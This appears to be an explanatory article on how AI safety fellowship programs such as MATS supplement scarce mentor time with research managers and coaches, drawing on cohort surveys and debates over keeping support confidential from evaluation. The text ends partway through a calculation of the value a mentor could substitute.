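# Research managers and layered supervision in AI safety research programs

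## Why mentor time is scarce and what supervision consists of

Layered supervision divides the work of supervising a researcher among several people or groups instead of leaving it all to one mentor. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, the practice developed inside cohort programs. These are fixed-length research fellowships that admit early-career researchers as a group, place them with senior researchers as mentors, and fund them to work on a project. Most mentors have their own research to do and can give each newcomer a few hours a week at best. The programs have therefore hired staff, organized teams, and added stages before and after the main research period to provide the supervision that mentors have no time for.

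### How a cohort program works

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) operates in Berkeley and London and has published unusually detailed accounts of how it works. Its fifth cohort, in winter 2023-24, had 63 scholars, whom recent documents call fellows. By September 2026 the program was taking about 300 a year, according to the MATS job notice *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026).

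MATS selects mentors before it selects scholars. Its report on the winter 2023-24 cohort lists the questions it asks about a candidate mentor, including how much their research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and what the mentor would otherwise do with the time. MATS then chooses scholars to each mentor's specifications, because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. That winter, 429 people applied and 15% were accepted, with acceptance rates for individual mentors ranging from 2.6% to 33%.

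Mentors spend time choosing scholars before any supervision begins. In winter 2023-24 MATS could afford outside programming tests for only 20-32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application by hand to decide who would be tested. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS runs its own evaluations first. Mentors then review, interview and rank the remaining applicants, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

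A stream consists of a mentor, or a small team of mentors, and their scholars. Scholars do full-time research during the main phase, which lasts 10 to 12 weeks. They traditionally submit a research plan midway, describing the risk they want to address and the steps of the project, and present their findings at the end. Those who want to continue can apply for an extension, a further funded period with less frequent mentoring. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the program page for the cohort that began on September 28, the extension lasts 6 to 12 months and roughly 80% of recent applicants have received one.

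Other programs follow a similar pattern. Pivotal has run seven cohorts, has 129 alumni and typically accepts about 3% of applicants. ERA gives each scholar a mentor and a research manager. MARS organizes its scholars in research groups. One research manager looked after six of these groups in winter 2025-26 and drew on the experience in *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, which uses a group of one mentor and three or four scholars as its model case. Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, runs the Astra Fellowship, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own fellows program. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what organizations have written about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026.

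### The tasks of supervision

A supervisor in one of these programs has at least seven jobs. These overlap (a conversation about a stalled experiment can turn out to be about lack of sleep), but some require much more of the mentor's own knowledge than others.

| Task | What it involves | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a direction | Judging which question is worth several months, and when to drop it | The mentor, mostly; others can help a scholar think through the options |
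| Technical advice | Choosing methods, designing experiments, reading results | The mentor for the hard judgments; colleagues and peers for code and tools |
| Planning | Turning a direction into steps and deadlines | Someone else can work out the plan with the scholar; the mentor checks it |
| Accountability | Following up on what the scholar meant to do | Almost anyone reliable |
| Wellbeing | Noticing overwork, low motivation or conflict, and helping | Someone else, perhaps better than the mentor |
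| Careers | Weighing jobs, writing grant applications, meeting people | Shared: the mentor has the contacts, others have the time |
| Evaluation | Judging the work and vouching for the scholar | The mentor for references; trained graders for written assignments |

The first two rows depend on what researchers call taste, meaning good judgment about which questions to pursue, which assumptions to test and when to give up on a line of work. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that taste was perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to cultivate. A program can't get it cheaply by hiring a coach. ERA's division of labor fits this, since its mentors adjust the scope of a project before the fellowship and discuss field-specific questions during it.

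Technical advice has several parts, and a mentor may not provide all of them. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offers strategic direction but tells applicants he "will not debug code". Another expects scholars to work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student from his group, who will give feedback about once a week. Defining the project is also part of supervision, and some mentors do it before the scholar arrives. MATS streams differ in who picks the project. The mentors of one cybersecurity stream assign the direction and leave the tactics to the scholar, while mentors in other streams offer a short list of projects or let scholars propose their own.

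Mentors can more easily hand over planning, accountability and wellbeing, and may drop them anyway when they have little time. After its summer 2023 cohort, MATS observed that mentors often had only about one to two hours a week, enough to discuss just the technical side of the research. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, by a former MATS research manager, describes a default of one 30-minute meeting a week about what the scholar has done and what to do next. The research manager works with the scholar on everything else.

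Scholars also have a reason to hide wellbeing problems from their mentors, whose opinions help decide who gets an extension and may reach outside grantmakers. MATS gives this as a reason for offering support from other staff by default, and it tries to keep its community health work separate from evaluation where appropriate. A second person may hear about problems that a scholar would not tell the mentor, however much time the mentor had.

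Programs can delegate some of the evaluation of scholars. MATS, for example, paid program alumni to grade research plans against a written rubric, which gave every scholar comments and a mark. References are harder to delegate. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 put great weight on endorsements from researchers whose standards they already knew, and very little on generic academic recommendations. The value of such an endorsement depends on who gives it and how closely that person has seen the scholar work, so a mentor who delegates too much of the contact with a scholar will have less to write about.

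### How many hours mentors have

In its call for applications to the winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS promised each scholar at least one hour a week with their mentor, and its autumn 2026 page gives the same minimum. Scholars in the winter cohort estimated that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of 3.0. The gap implies that a minority of scholars got much more time than the rest. The median is 5% of a 40-hour week, or 20 hours over a ten-week main phase. These estimates cover only communication, so they may miss time that mentors spent reviewing drafts alone.

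Mentors describe a similar range for their autumn 2026 streams. Several offer one weekly meeting, either an hour or 30 to 60 minutes long, and take questions over Slack in between. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group in Berkeley, promises at least an hour a week and says two or three are not uncommon.

MATS asked its winter 2023-24 mentors where the time would have come from if they had taken one more scholar. For 95%, it would have come at the expense of progress on their own projects, and for 20%, from the time they spent on their other scholars. The survey also asked what mentors would have done that winter without MATS, and 74% of those who answered said that mentoring had displaced work on projects they were pursuing anyway. MATS chose these mentors because it thinks their research matters, so by its own judgment, mentoring takes time away from valuable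 work.

The report counts 20 mentors in its introduction but 23 (7 returning and 16 new) in the section that names them. MATS also gives 20 on its web page for the cohort. Either way, 20% of mentors is only four or five people. Mentors had an average of 3.2 scholars each if there were 20 mentors, or 2.7 if there were 23, but the number varied widely. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), took ten scholars into the main phase by himself.

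Funding as well as mentor time limited the number of scholars that winter, and for most mentors funding was probably the tighter limit. MATS could not afford to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so it allocated places by how much it valued the next scholar for each mentor. Most mentors received fewer scholars than the maximum they had requested, though some reached it and two exceeded it. Elsewhere in the same report, MATS quotes its own earlier statement that mentor time is its limiting constraint. Both can be true of different years, but the winter figures can't show that freeing mentor time would have let MATS admit more scholars. MATS expected that effect only in a better-funded cohort.

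More recently, MATS concluded from the 2025 interviews that a shortage of senior people able to supervise was a major bottleneck for technical organizations, including some that had funding, because each senior researcher can take only a limited number of juniors before quality drops. MATS presents this as a synthesis of impressions and gives no measurement of where the limit lies. The finding is also about employers rather than training programs, although the same researchers often mentor in both.

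*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, however, reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have capacity for. Yet *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, describes far more applicants than programs have the capacity to accept. The most likely explanation is that programs have plenty of applicants but judge too few of them good enough to fill their places. Where this is true, the admission standard limits cohort size, and extra mentor capacity would go unused unless better support persuaded programs to accept people who need more support.

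### A simple capacity formula

For a mentor who does have suitable applicants waiting, and a program that can pay for them, the arithmetic is short:

> scholars per mentor = weekly mentoring hours / hours per scholar

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mentor has 6 hours a week for mentoring and spends 2 hours on each scholar. The mentor can take 3 scholars. If someone else does half an hour of that work for each scholar, such as chasing deadlines and working out plans, the mentor spends 1.5 hours on each and can take 4.

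The extra place depends on several assumptions, most importantly that quality doesn't drop. The other person has to do the half hour of work about as well as the mentor would, and the mentor must not lose information that came with it. For example, a mentor who never discusses deadlines may learn too late that a project is in trouble. Thin supervision may also be a problem in general, since MATS alumni have reported getting less value from mentors who had little time for them.

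The mentor must also spend the freed time on another scholar, which the survey gives reason to doubt. For 95% of mentors, the competing use of an hour was their own research, so a mentor who gets two hours back may well spend them on that. MATS reasonably counts this as a benefit too, but it doesn't increase the number of scholars. The formula also treats the 6 hours as fixed. This best fits mentors who would take time from their existing scholars to supervise a new one, and only 20% reported that they would.

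A research manager saves the mentor that half hour of work only if the mentor was already doing it. A mentor who meets a scholar for 30 minutes a week and talks only about research has almost nothing to hand over. In that case, adding a research manager gives the scholar support that was missing, which may be very valuable, but does not increase the mentor's capacity. The time savings should be largest for mentors who now do everything themselves.

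Coordination also takes time. The illustration gives a capacity of exactly 4, so if the mentor spends even five minutes a week per scholar reading the other person's notes, capacity falls to about 3.8, or 3 whole scholars. Shared meetings increase capacity. The formula counts the mentor's time separately for each scholar, but an hour-long meeting with a team of three on one project takes one hour of the mentor's time, not three.

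A program that relieves its mentors by hiring research managers has to recruit a second scarce group of people. The September 2026 job notice from MATS lists research management capacity, along with funding, office space and housing, among the constraints that affect how many scholars each mentor gets. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find.

Programs have added four layers around the mentor. Research managers are employees who meet scholars regularly, often weekly, to discuss progress, planning, wellbeing and careers, and they often report to the mentor. Peers and project teams answer some everyday questions, and in the stream run by Anthropic researchers at MATS, some teams meet daily without their mentors. Scoping stages let scholars test a project before committing to it; the same stream allows about a week for trying out projects before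 scholars submit their preferences. Extensions give selected scholars more months with less mentoring each week, although a mentor who also takes new scholars in the next cohort then has both groups at once.

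## From optional coaching to assigned research managers, 2022 to 2023

Research management at MATS began in winter 2022-23 as Scholar Support, which offered one-to-one sessions on planning research, choosing a career path, working more productively and communicating with mentors and colleagues. Scholars could book a session if they wanted one.

The staff, whom MATS called Scholar Support Specialists, took over some jobs that mentors would otherwise do. They brainstormed with scholars, helped them set goals, settled conflicts between them, and listened as scholars explained problems aloud to understand them better (rubber-ducking). They also did things that few people expect of a mentor, such as sending reminders or helping scholars get more out of short mentor meetings. They talked with scholars and MATS's leadership, but did not usually meet the mentors.

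MATS deliberately kept coaching separate from evaluation. In spring 2023 it gave three aims for Scholar Support: to add one-to-one planning and problem-solving to what mentors provided, to leave scholars more time for research, and to "air-gap" support from evaluation. The air gap meant that what a scholar told a coach would not reach the people who judged the scholar, so scholars could get help with problems they would not take to their mentor.

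### The case for separating evaluation from support

Ryan Kidd, who had a management role at MATS, made the argument for this separation in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* (2022). Evaluators, such as examiners and grantmakers, look for people's flaws, while supporters, such as counselors and coaches, help people overcome them. Both do their jobs better when they know more about those flaws. Someone who admits to a problem may therefore get help from a supporter but a worse verdict from an evaluator. If that person expects the supporter to pass the admission on, the safest course is to tell neither.

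Kidd doubts that promising not to hold such admissions against anyone would work for evaluators, because the promise is hard to enforce in a way that convinces candidates. Even when the law forbids employers to count something against applicants, such as a disability, applicants may not trust them to comply. Other facts, such as a drug problem, might be legitimate grounds for a worse evaluation, and then evaluators can't honestly promise to ignore them. Evaluators may also be bad at helping, because they may lack the training or worry that making an exception for one candidate will make their judgments inconsistent.

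Kidd's solution is to give the two jobs to different people, limit what they can tell each other, and tell everyone what the limits are. He makes an exception for information that might prevent harm to others. Telling scholars about the limits is essential, because otherwise they will act as if the coach will pass on what they say.

If Kidd is right about how people behave, confidentiality keeps less information from the evaluator than it seems to. A scholar who would hide a problem from anyone connected with the evaluator would not have told the evaluator anyway, so nothing is lost when she tells a confidential coach. The harm comes when confidentiality also covers ordinary problems. A scholar may tell her coach about a broken dataset that she would gladly have mentioned to her mentor, and if the coach keeps the whole conversation private, the mentor may not find out for another week.

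Readers of the post questioned how often people hide things from evaluators. One commenter, calebp, had heard of many people in effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, with close ties to AI safety) who were very open with hiring managers and funders because they wanted them to decide well. Linda Linsefors replied that she used to do this but had stopped. She said she could never convey everything relevant, and funders gave her no chance to clear up misunderstandings. She now kept quiet about a personal issue if it looked likely to interfere with her work and her reasons for thinking it wouldn't were complicated. Her concern applies even to fair evaluators, since they can misjudge someone when they have only part of the story.

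Another commenter, Linch, pointed out that ordinary managers both help and judge the people under them. Kidd acknowledged that he had to do both in his own job, but thought that organizations should still have someone focused on support. Linsefors also objected to his example of a confidential service, the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, because she thought it was not separate from evaluation at all. If she was right, even a careful advocate of air gaps had misjudged whether one existed, and scholars looking at a program from outside would find it even harder to tell.

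Mentors are the most obvious evaluators at MATS, but its executives also chose which scholars would enter the extension after the summer 2023 program. They accepted 25 of 33 applicants, based mainly on mentors' endorsements, grades for research plans, and whether the scholar had secured outside funding. Because the coaches also worked for MATS, completely separating coaching from evaluation would require a boundary within the organization as well as one between coaches and mentors.

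### What scholars reported in summer 2023

The first detailed figures on Scholar Support come from the summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 scholars, 15 mentors and an eight-week main phase. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of five coaches. Forty-nine scholars met a coach at least once, and 35 met one more than once. They spent 160 hours in 197 meetings, an average of just under 50 minutes per meeting. The average user spent 3.4 hours with the coaches over the summer.

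Use varied widely around that average. Ten scholars took up half of the hours, about eight hours each, or an hour a week. The other 39 users averaged about two hours each over the summer, or 15 minutes a week, and 11 scholars never came. With five coaches over eight weeks, 160 hours is only four hours of meetings per coach per week. The coaches had other work, including workshops and office hours, but a shortage of appointments was probably not the main reason that so many scholars came rarely or never.

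Users rated their likelihood of recommending the service at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and its net promoter score (the share answering 9 or 10 minus the share answering 6 or lower) was +28. MATS also asked scholars how large a grant they would have needed instead of the sessions to be equally satisfied, and how many extra productive hours the sessions had given them over the previous eight weeks. Both questions came from a 2020 review by Lynette Bye, a coach who had tried to measure her own impact.

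| Question to users of Scholar Support | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant equivalent | $3,705 | $750 |
| Productive hours gained over eight weeks | 22 | 8 |

The mean grant equivalent is almost five times the median, because a minority of users valued the coaching far more highly than the rest. A simple calculation shows by how much. Everyone in the lower half of the answers gave $750 or less, so the lower half can account for at most about 10% of the total value:

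> largest possible share of the lower half = (median / 2) / mean = 375 / 3,705 ≈ 10%

The upper half therefore accounts for at least 90%. For productive hours, the same calculation gives the upper half at least 82%.

One scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed to MATS that this was not a typo. The scholar cited help with prioritizing, choosing a project, navigating the field, careers, personal difficulties and specific meetings. That answer raises the mean a lot, but it doesn't account for the whole gap between the mean and the median. The answers on productive hours add up to 658, which at a mean of 22 implies about 30 respondents. If 30 people also answered the question about grants, removing the $40,000 would lower the mean to about $2,450. If all 49 users answered, the mean would fall to about $2,950. Both figures are more than three times the median, so several other people must also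 have named large sums.

The median is more useful to a scholar deciding whether to book a session, since half of the respondents put the value at $750 or less. A program deciding whether to pay for five coaches needs the total value, which is the mean multiplied by the number of users. But the mean depends heavily on the answers that are hardest to trust, because people who never had to pay for the service have little basis for choosing between $20,000 and $40,000.

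At that summer's scholar stipend of $40 an hour, the median gain of 8 hours is worth $320 and the mean gain of 22 hours is worth $880, both well below the corresponding grant equivalents. Scholars may have valued an hour of research at much more than their stipend, or valued benefits that don't show up as hours, such as a better choice of career. The survey results are consistent with either explanation. If about 30 of 49 users answered, satisfied users may also have been overrepresented, which would make all the averages too high.

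MATS also asked users how much of the coaches' value their mentor could have provided with enough time, and 35% answered little or none, 50% some, and 15% nearly all. Most (55%) thought their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if they asked. Rocket and colleagues take these answers as support for their theory that specialized coaches are better than many mentors at some things and that mentors are short of time. This seems right, although the 50% who answered "some" could support either claim.

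The survey gives much less support to the argument about secrecy. Twenty-eight users described in writing what had helped them. The most common answers were career planning (28%) and deciding which tasks to do first (25%), followed by general problem-solving (14%), accountability (10%) and tools for understanding procrastination (10%). A few mentioned rubber-ducking, overcoming procrastination, better communication with mentors and peers, or a useful line of questioning. Apart from procrastination, most scholars could have discussed most of these subjects in front of their mentor. The list doesn't refute Kidd, because people who had used the coaching for something painful may have preferred to leave it out of a survey, but it suggests that much of what coaches and scholars discussed did not need to be kept secret.

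### What the coaches and mentors could not see

MATS found two faults in this arrangement, and both came from keeping coaches and mentors apart.

One problem was that nobody outside the mentor's own meetings had a view of a whole stream. Two scholars with the same mentor could see different coaches, and neither coach would notice that both scholars were stuck on the same thing. Scholars with the same mentor would often have had different coaches, since the summer cohort averaged four scholars per mentor. If four scholars each chose one of five coaches at random, they would have about three different coaches between them on average, and all four would share a coach less than 1% of the time. Scholars don't choose at random, but some chose no coach at all, so the coaches saw even less of each stream.

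The other fault was that coaches and mentors each held information the other could have used. Rocket and colleagues thought it plausible that strict confidentiality "leaves too much value on the table". Mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were getting on, and scholars would benefit from a coach who understood what their mentor wanted, especially when the mentor's research direction changed during the program. For example, a coach might help a scholar decide between two experiments without knowing that the mentor has lost interest in one of them.

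A mentor can tell a coach about a stream's goals without compromising scholars' confidentiality, so MATS could have kept coaches informed of those goals while preserving the air gap. It could also have assigned one coach to each stream, who would then have spotted shared obstacles and could have told the scholars to talk to each other. Only the mentors' lack of knowledge about their scholars' progress required someone to pass information from scholar to mentor.

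MATS also found that some scholars had no one to debug code, teach them new software tools or answer technical questions about machine learning. Coaches did not explicitly cover this kind of help, and mentors only sometimes did. Coaching for about an hour a week worked better for short-term obstacles than for skills that take long practice, such as programming or reading papers. To meet these needs, MATS considered office hours, reading groups and ways for scholars to help each other.

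### The autumn 2023 pilot with Ethan Perez

After the summer program, MATS ran an extension from September 18, 2023 to January 1, 2024, during which it tried a different arrangement. Its program coordinator in London worked with Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who had first mentored for MATS that summer. They called the new role research management.

The weekly routine had three steps. First, a MATS employee held a check-in with each of Perez's scholars, which the scholars had to attend. The employee asked four questions:

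- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- Has anything changed in how much computing power you use or need?
- Do you have any feedback for Ethan this week?

The research manager then condensed the answers into a report for Perez, so he could see each scholar's progress and obstacles. Because the same manager spoke to all of Perez's scholars, the manager could also notice problems that several of them shared, and got to know Perez well enough to understand what he would want to hear about.

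| | Scholar Support | The 2023 pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attendance | Optional, by appointment | Mandatory, every week |
| Main subject | Planning, productivity, careers, communication | Progress and obstacles in the research |
| Staff for one stream | Possibly several coaches | One research manager |
| Contact between staff and mentor | Usually none | A working relationship and a weekly report |

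The questions cover fewer subjects than scholars brought to Scholar Support, and none is about health, motivation or careers. The first two are ones a mentor would ask at the start of any meeting. The third is about something the program's staff can often fix without the mentor. The fourth lets a scholar criticize the mentor through somebody else, which may be easier than doing it in person, although in a small stream the mentor can often guess who made the comment.

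In an invented example of how an answer could change a meeting, a scholar called Ines is testing whether language models abandon correct answers when a user disagrees with them. On Monday she tells the research manager that the project is slower than planned. Two people grading the models' responses disagree about what counts as abandoning an answer, so she intends to spend the week relabeling 400 responses by hand. She will run out of computing credit on Thursday, and she would like quicker comments on her drafts. At the end she adds that she has been sleeping badly since a breakup.

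The manager has just spoken to Paul, another scholar in the stream, who has written instructions for labeling very similar responses. On Tuesday the manager requests more computing credit for Ines, then sends the mentor a short note. The note covers the disagreement between the graders, the plan to relabel everything, Paul's instructions, and the request for quicker comments, but leaves out the breakup and the sleep.

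Without the note, Ines might have spent most of Wednesday's half-hour meeting presenting partial results and raised the labels only in the last five minutes. The mentor would not have known about Paul's work. With the note, the mentor starts by asking whether the disputed responses affect Ines's main result. They look at 20 of the responses, agree that they don't, and decide that Ines should set aside the ambiguous cases and use Paul's instructions for the rest. This frees most of her week. The manager only had to recognize that the mentor should hear about the research question before the meeting, not know how to settle it.

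Perez told MATS that the notes were adding "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and that he wished they had started sooner. If a mentor can get most of the value of a routine check-in by reading a page, the notes could free up mentoring time, which Scholar Support could do only indirectly. However, Perez did not say he had stopped meeting his scholars.

MATS concluded that the pilot had exceeded expectations and switched to offering mainly research management in the winter 2023-24 program. The evidence for such a large change was thin. It came from one mentor, who had helped try out the scheme, and MATS published his praise without comparable testimony from his scholars. The pilot also took place in an extension, when scholars had already spent a summer on research and mentors usually met them less often. A weekly note is more useful to a mentor who has less contact with scholars.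 Scholars at the start of a project might also have needs that the four questions don't cover.

The pilot also can't show which of its changes helped, because they all happened at the same time. Attendance became mandatory, the conversation moved toward research, one person covered the stream, and the mentor began to receive reports. Perez's comment was about the notes, but they may have been good because every scholar had to attend or because the manager knew the whole stream. MATS could have made either of those changes without reporting to the mentor.

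### What happens to confidentiality

A research manager who reports to the mentor weakens the separation that Kidd had argued for a year earlier. Kidd's concern was with what the evaluator learns, and even a manager with no say in whether a scholar gets an extension can supply the information that decides it. The mandatory weekly check-in adds to the problem. Scholars could avoid Scholar Support without attracting the mentor's attention, but both manager and mentor can see when a scholar skips a required meeting or says little in it.

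For much of what scholars say, this does no harm. Ines would have told her mentor about the computing credit and the disagreement between graders anyway, so reporting them saves time and breaks no confidence. Her breakup is also fairly easy to handle, because the mentor doesn't need to know about it and the manager can leave it out. The difficult cases are facts that the mentor has good reason to want and the scholar has good reason to hide. For example, a scholar may have done almost no work for two weeks, no longer believe in the project, or not understand the method the mentor suggested. Reporting such facts teaches scholars to stop mentioning them, but withholding them leaves the mentor supervising the project without knowing its real state.

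MATS first relied on scholars' consent. Rocket and colleagues announced that staff would summarize scholars' obstacles and research directions for mentors "with scholar consent". This gives scholars some control, and works best if the manager asks about particular items ("may I tell your mentor about the graders?") rather than asking once for general permission. But a scholar may not feel free to refuse someone who works for the program that will decide on the extension. By refusing, the scholar also reveals to the manager that there is something to hide. To give meaningful consent, the scholar has to guess how the mentor will read the note, and Linsefors had found that she could not control this with funders.

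Managers also edit what they pass on. Cameron Holmes, a research manager in MATS's London office in 2025, writes in *About my Job* that he offers mentors a summary of meeting notes with anything sensitive removed. He sees his core responsibility as being to the scholars, and his tasks include advocating for their interests. When the London managers discussed difficult situations with each other, they used anonymized examples. Holmes speaks only for himself and writes mostly about the extension, so other managers may work differently.

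A manager can edit out a private detail, but the mentor often still sees its effects. Ines's mentor won't read that she is sleeping badly but may read that she is behind schedule, and may conclude that she is slow or doesn't care about the project. The manager then has to either leave that false impression uncorrected or reveal something Ines said in confidence. The best option is probably to ask Ines what she would like the mentor to know, though the manager has to foresee the misunderstanding to do so. The manager also decides what counts as sensitive, but some scholars would be more embarrassed to admit that they don't understand linear algebra than that they are sleeping badly.

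Research managers report to the program as well as to the mentor. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a former manager in the London office, describes contact with MATS as part of the job, so that the organization can follow patterns and see how engaged scholars are. This helps a program notice, for instance, that scholars in several streams are waiting for computing power. But a scholar's consent to a note for the mentor doesn't cover what the manager tells colleagues, some of whom may help decide who stays. To judge what is safe to say, a scholar would need to know what the manager shares with the mentor and what they share with colleagues.

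Alongside the research managers, MATS kept its community health work as a more private option and tried to separate it from evaluation. In the summer and winter programs of 2023, scholars could see a community manager about conflicts with other scholars or their mentor, for emotional support, or for a referral to a doctor or therapist. In summer 2023, about 15% of scholars accounted for most of the meetings. The median scholar reported gaining no productive hours from the service, and the total reported by all respondents was 202 hours. Some scholars who never used the service were glad it existed.

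A confidential community manager is enough for scholars who recognize that they have a private problem and are willing to take it to a second person. This helps less when a scholar mentions poor sleep while explaining a missed deadline, because the research manager then knows about it even if they refer the scholar to the community manager. It also leaves open what to do when the private problem is the research problem, as when anxiety keeps a scholar from showing anyone unfinished work.

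One reader of the summer retrospective suggested sharing figures instead of stories. If mentors knew what share of scholars were depressed, for example, they could take that into account with everyone, and no coach would have to identify anybody. This works for a cohort of 60, but in a stream of four, a mentor who is told that one scholar is struggling will soon work out which one. Figures would also not help with Ines's labels, because the pilot's reports were valuable for connecting a particular scholar with a particular obstacle.

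MATS could have measured whether scholars became more guarded once managers reported to mentors, but its published questions about Scholar Support from summer 2023 don't provide a baseline. MATS asked scholars how valuable the sessions were and whether a mentor could have replaced them, but not what they would have held back from a coach who wrote to their mentor. In comments from the following winter, some scholars described talking to their research managers about sleep and emotional difficulties, so the new arrangement clearly did not silence everyone. But those comments come from people who did speak up. In the notes and the survey, a scholar who decided in the first week to discuss only progress and computing credit would look much like one who had nothing else to discuss.

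## What the first full cohort with research managers reported

In winter 2023-24, MATS offered research managers to most of its streams throughout the ten-week main phase, from January 8 to March 15, 2024. It then surveyed scholars and mentors on how much the managers had helped them. Its earlier published figures on Scholar Support came only from scholars, so the winter surveys were the first to show how this kind of help benefited both groups.

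### Who answered and what MATS asked

Of the 63 scholars, 56 completed the final survey, and MATS reports that 92% of them had met a research manager at least once. The mentors' grant equivalents total $88,000 and average $5,900, which suggests that about 15 mentors answered. Answers to one question split 57%, 36% and 7%, which fits 14 people (eight, five and one). MATS separately asked mentors who had no research manager that winter whether they would have liked one.

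Dividing the scholars' total of $95,810 by their average of $1,711 likewise gives 56, so apparently everyone who completed the survey put a value on research management, including the four or five people who never met a manager. Rocket and colleagues had asked only the scholars who used Scholar Support about it, so the winter averages probably include a few zeros that the summer averages leave out.

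MATS repeated the summer questions about grant equivalents and productive hours, and also asked by what percentage research management had changed the amount scholars accomplished. It told scholars to value the meetings with hindsight. The question about hours asked for a total, so a scholar who gained two hours every week would answer 20, and one who gained two hours once would answer 2. Mentors answered the same questions about themselves.

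| | Scholars | Mentors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood to recommend, mean | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Net promoter score | +23 | +7 |
| Grant equivalent, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant equivalent, mean | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Extra accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extra accomplished, mean | 14% | 12% |
| Productive hours gained, median | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 21 | 8.9 |
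| Productive hours gained, total | 1,200 | 130 |

The mentors' net promoter score of +7 comes from only 14 or 15 people. It means that one more mentor answered 9 or 10 than answered 6 or lower. If one mentor had answered 9 instead of 8, the score would have roughly doubled.

The net promoter score also understates how satisfied mentors were. It counts a rating of 7 or 8 as neutral, though someone who gives that rating may well want to keep the service. Every mentor who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager, and all but one wanted the same person. All but one were content with the amount of time the manager had spent on their stream, and the other wanted more.

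### What scholars got from their managers

The median scholar rated both research management and mentoring 8 out of 10, but called research management a small portion of the value of MATS and mentoring a significant portion. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much the managers mattered. One scholar who called research management a small portion still described it as surprisingly useful and wished for the same thing during a PhD.

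Scholars described many kinds of help from their research managers. Managers set up cloud computing, commented on grant applications, followed up on things scholars had been putting off, and passed on what had worked for people in earlier cohorts. When a manager pressed one scholar to say exactly what was slowing the work down, the scholar realized it was near-constant lack of sleep. Another credited a manager with settling serious problems within a group. A scholar whose mentor knew the project only in outline still got enough guidance from the research manager, another scholar, and conversations with the rest of the cohort.

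The clearest explanation of why a research manager added little value came from an experienced researcher who worked alone and did not need help staying on track. This scholar found the manager's ideas for the research plan useful but thought the rest of the meetings were not a great use of time. ERA found a similar pattern when it surveyed the scholars in its 2023 fellowship, who also had research managers. They rated the managers highly overall, but some found them much more valuable than others did. ERA thought this probably depended on how involved the mentor was, how well the manager knew the field, and how much support the scholar felt they needed. One ERA scholar felt that their manager was not very invested in the project, and another noted that they and their manager had different levels of ambition for theirs.

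The typical scholar did not report a larger benefit from research management than from Scholar Support. The average rating was 7.9 for both, and the net promoter score fell slightly, from +28 to +23. The median gain in productive hours was 8 over the eight-week summer program with Scholar Support and 10 over the ten-week winter program with research management, or one hour a week in both. The median grant equivalent rose from $750 to $1,000, but the winter program was a quarter longer.

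The benefit seems to have reached more people in winter than in summer. Only 82% of the summer cohort had ever met a coach. By the same calculation, the lower half of users accounted for at most 10% of the total grant equivalent in summer and at most 29% in winter.

Part of this difference comes from the one summer answer of $40,000, without which the summer limit would have been about 13 to 15%. But one would also expect a wider spread from a service that scholars get without asking. In a discussion below the report, a MATS staff member said that research management was worth more than Scholar Support because managers approached every scholar in a stream and did not wait for people to come with a problem.

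### What mentors got from them

Mentors mainly described learning about problems earlier and handing over work they had no time for. One busy mentor was glad that the manager knew what MATS expected in its various reports, because the manager could help the scholar with structure while the mentor concentrated on content. The manager also told this mentor about small doubts and dissatisfactions, which the mentor could then address at the next meeting. Otherwise, the mentor would probably have noticed them much later or not at all. Another mentor thought the project would have gone in the same direction without a manager, but that settling on it would have taken longer.

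Mentors also had to spend some time with the managers, and MATS asked them to rate how valuable that time was. A 5 meant about as valuable as whatever else the mentor would have done with the time, and a 10 meant at least ten times as valuable. The average rating was 7.3. MATS did not define the steps in between, so the multiple depends on how one interprets them. If each step adds the same amount, 7.3 means about five times as valuable, and if each step multiplies by the same factor, it means about three times.

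One mentor liked having a second source in case there was something the scholar "doesn't say directly to me". That helps the mentor, but Kidd had wanted an air gap to prevent it. In the same survey, a scholar said the main benefit of research management was having someone with whom it was safe to discuss dilemmas and confusions. A manager can provide both benefits by telling the mentor about technical confusions and keeping personal ones private. But a scholar who read the mentor's comment might reasonably become more careful about what they tell the manager.

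A simple way to reduce this risk is to let scholars edit the reports before they go out. A person who had written the reports for Ethan Perez mentioned in the discussion at MATS that scholars used to do this. Editing gives scholars much more control than general consent, because they see the actual words and can correct misleading impressions and remove private details. It also takes some of their time each week.

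Another reader of the report worried that scholars won't learn to write to their mentors if managers do it for them. Scholars will need to keep a supervisor informed in any later job, so this reader suggested that managers gradually stop writing the reports and help scholars write their own. A staff member agreed that the skill was important but said that practicing it would take time away from research, and scholars have only ten weeks to finish a project. The staff member preferred a workshop near the end of the main phase, or practice during the extension.

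### Whether mentors could have done the same work

A scholar can find a research manager useful without needing one, if their mentor would otherwise have given the same help. MATS therefore asked scholars how much of the manager's value their mentor could have provided in the same amount of time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend that time if asked. Both answers matter because a mentor can replace a manager only if they are willing and able to spend the time and are good at the work, such as helping scholars plan.

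In symbols, with invented numbers to follow:

> value lost without a manager = value of the manager × (1 − share the mentor could provide × chance the mentor would)

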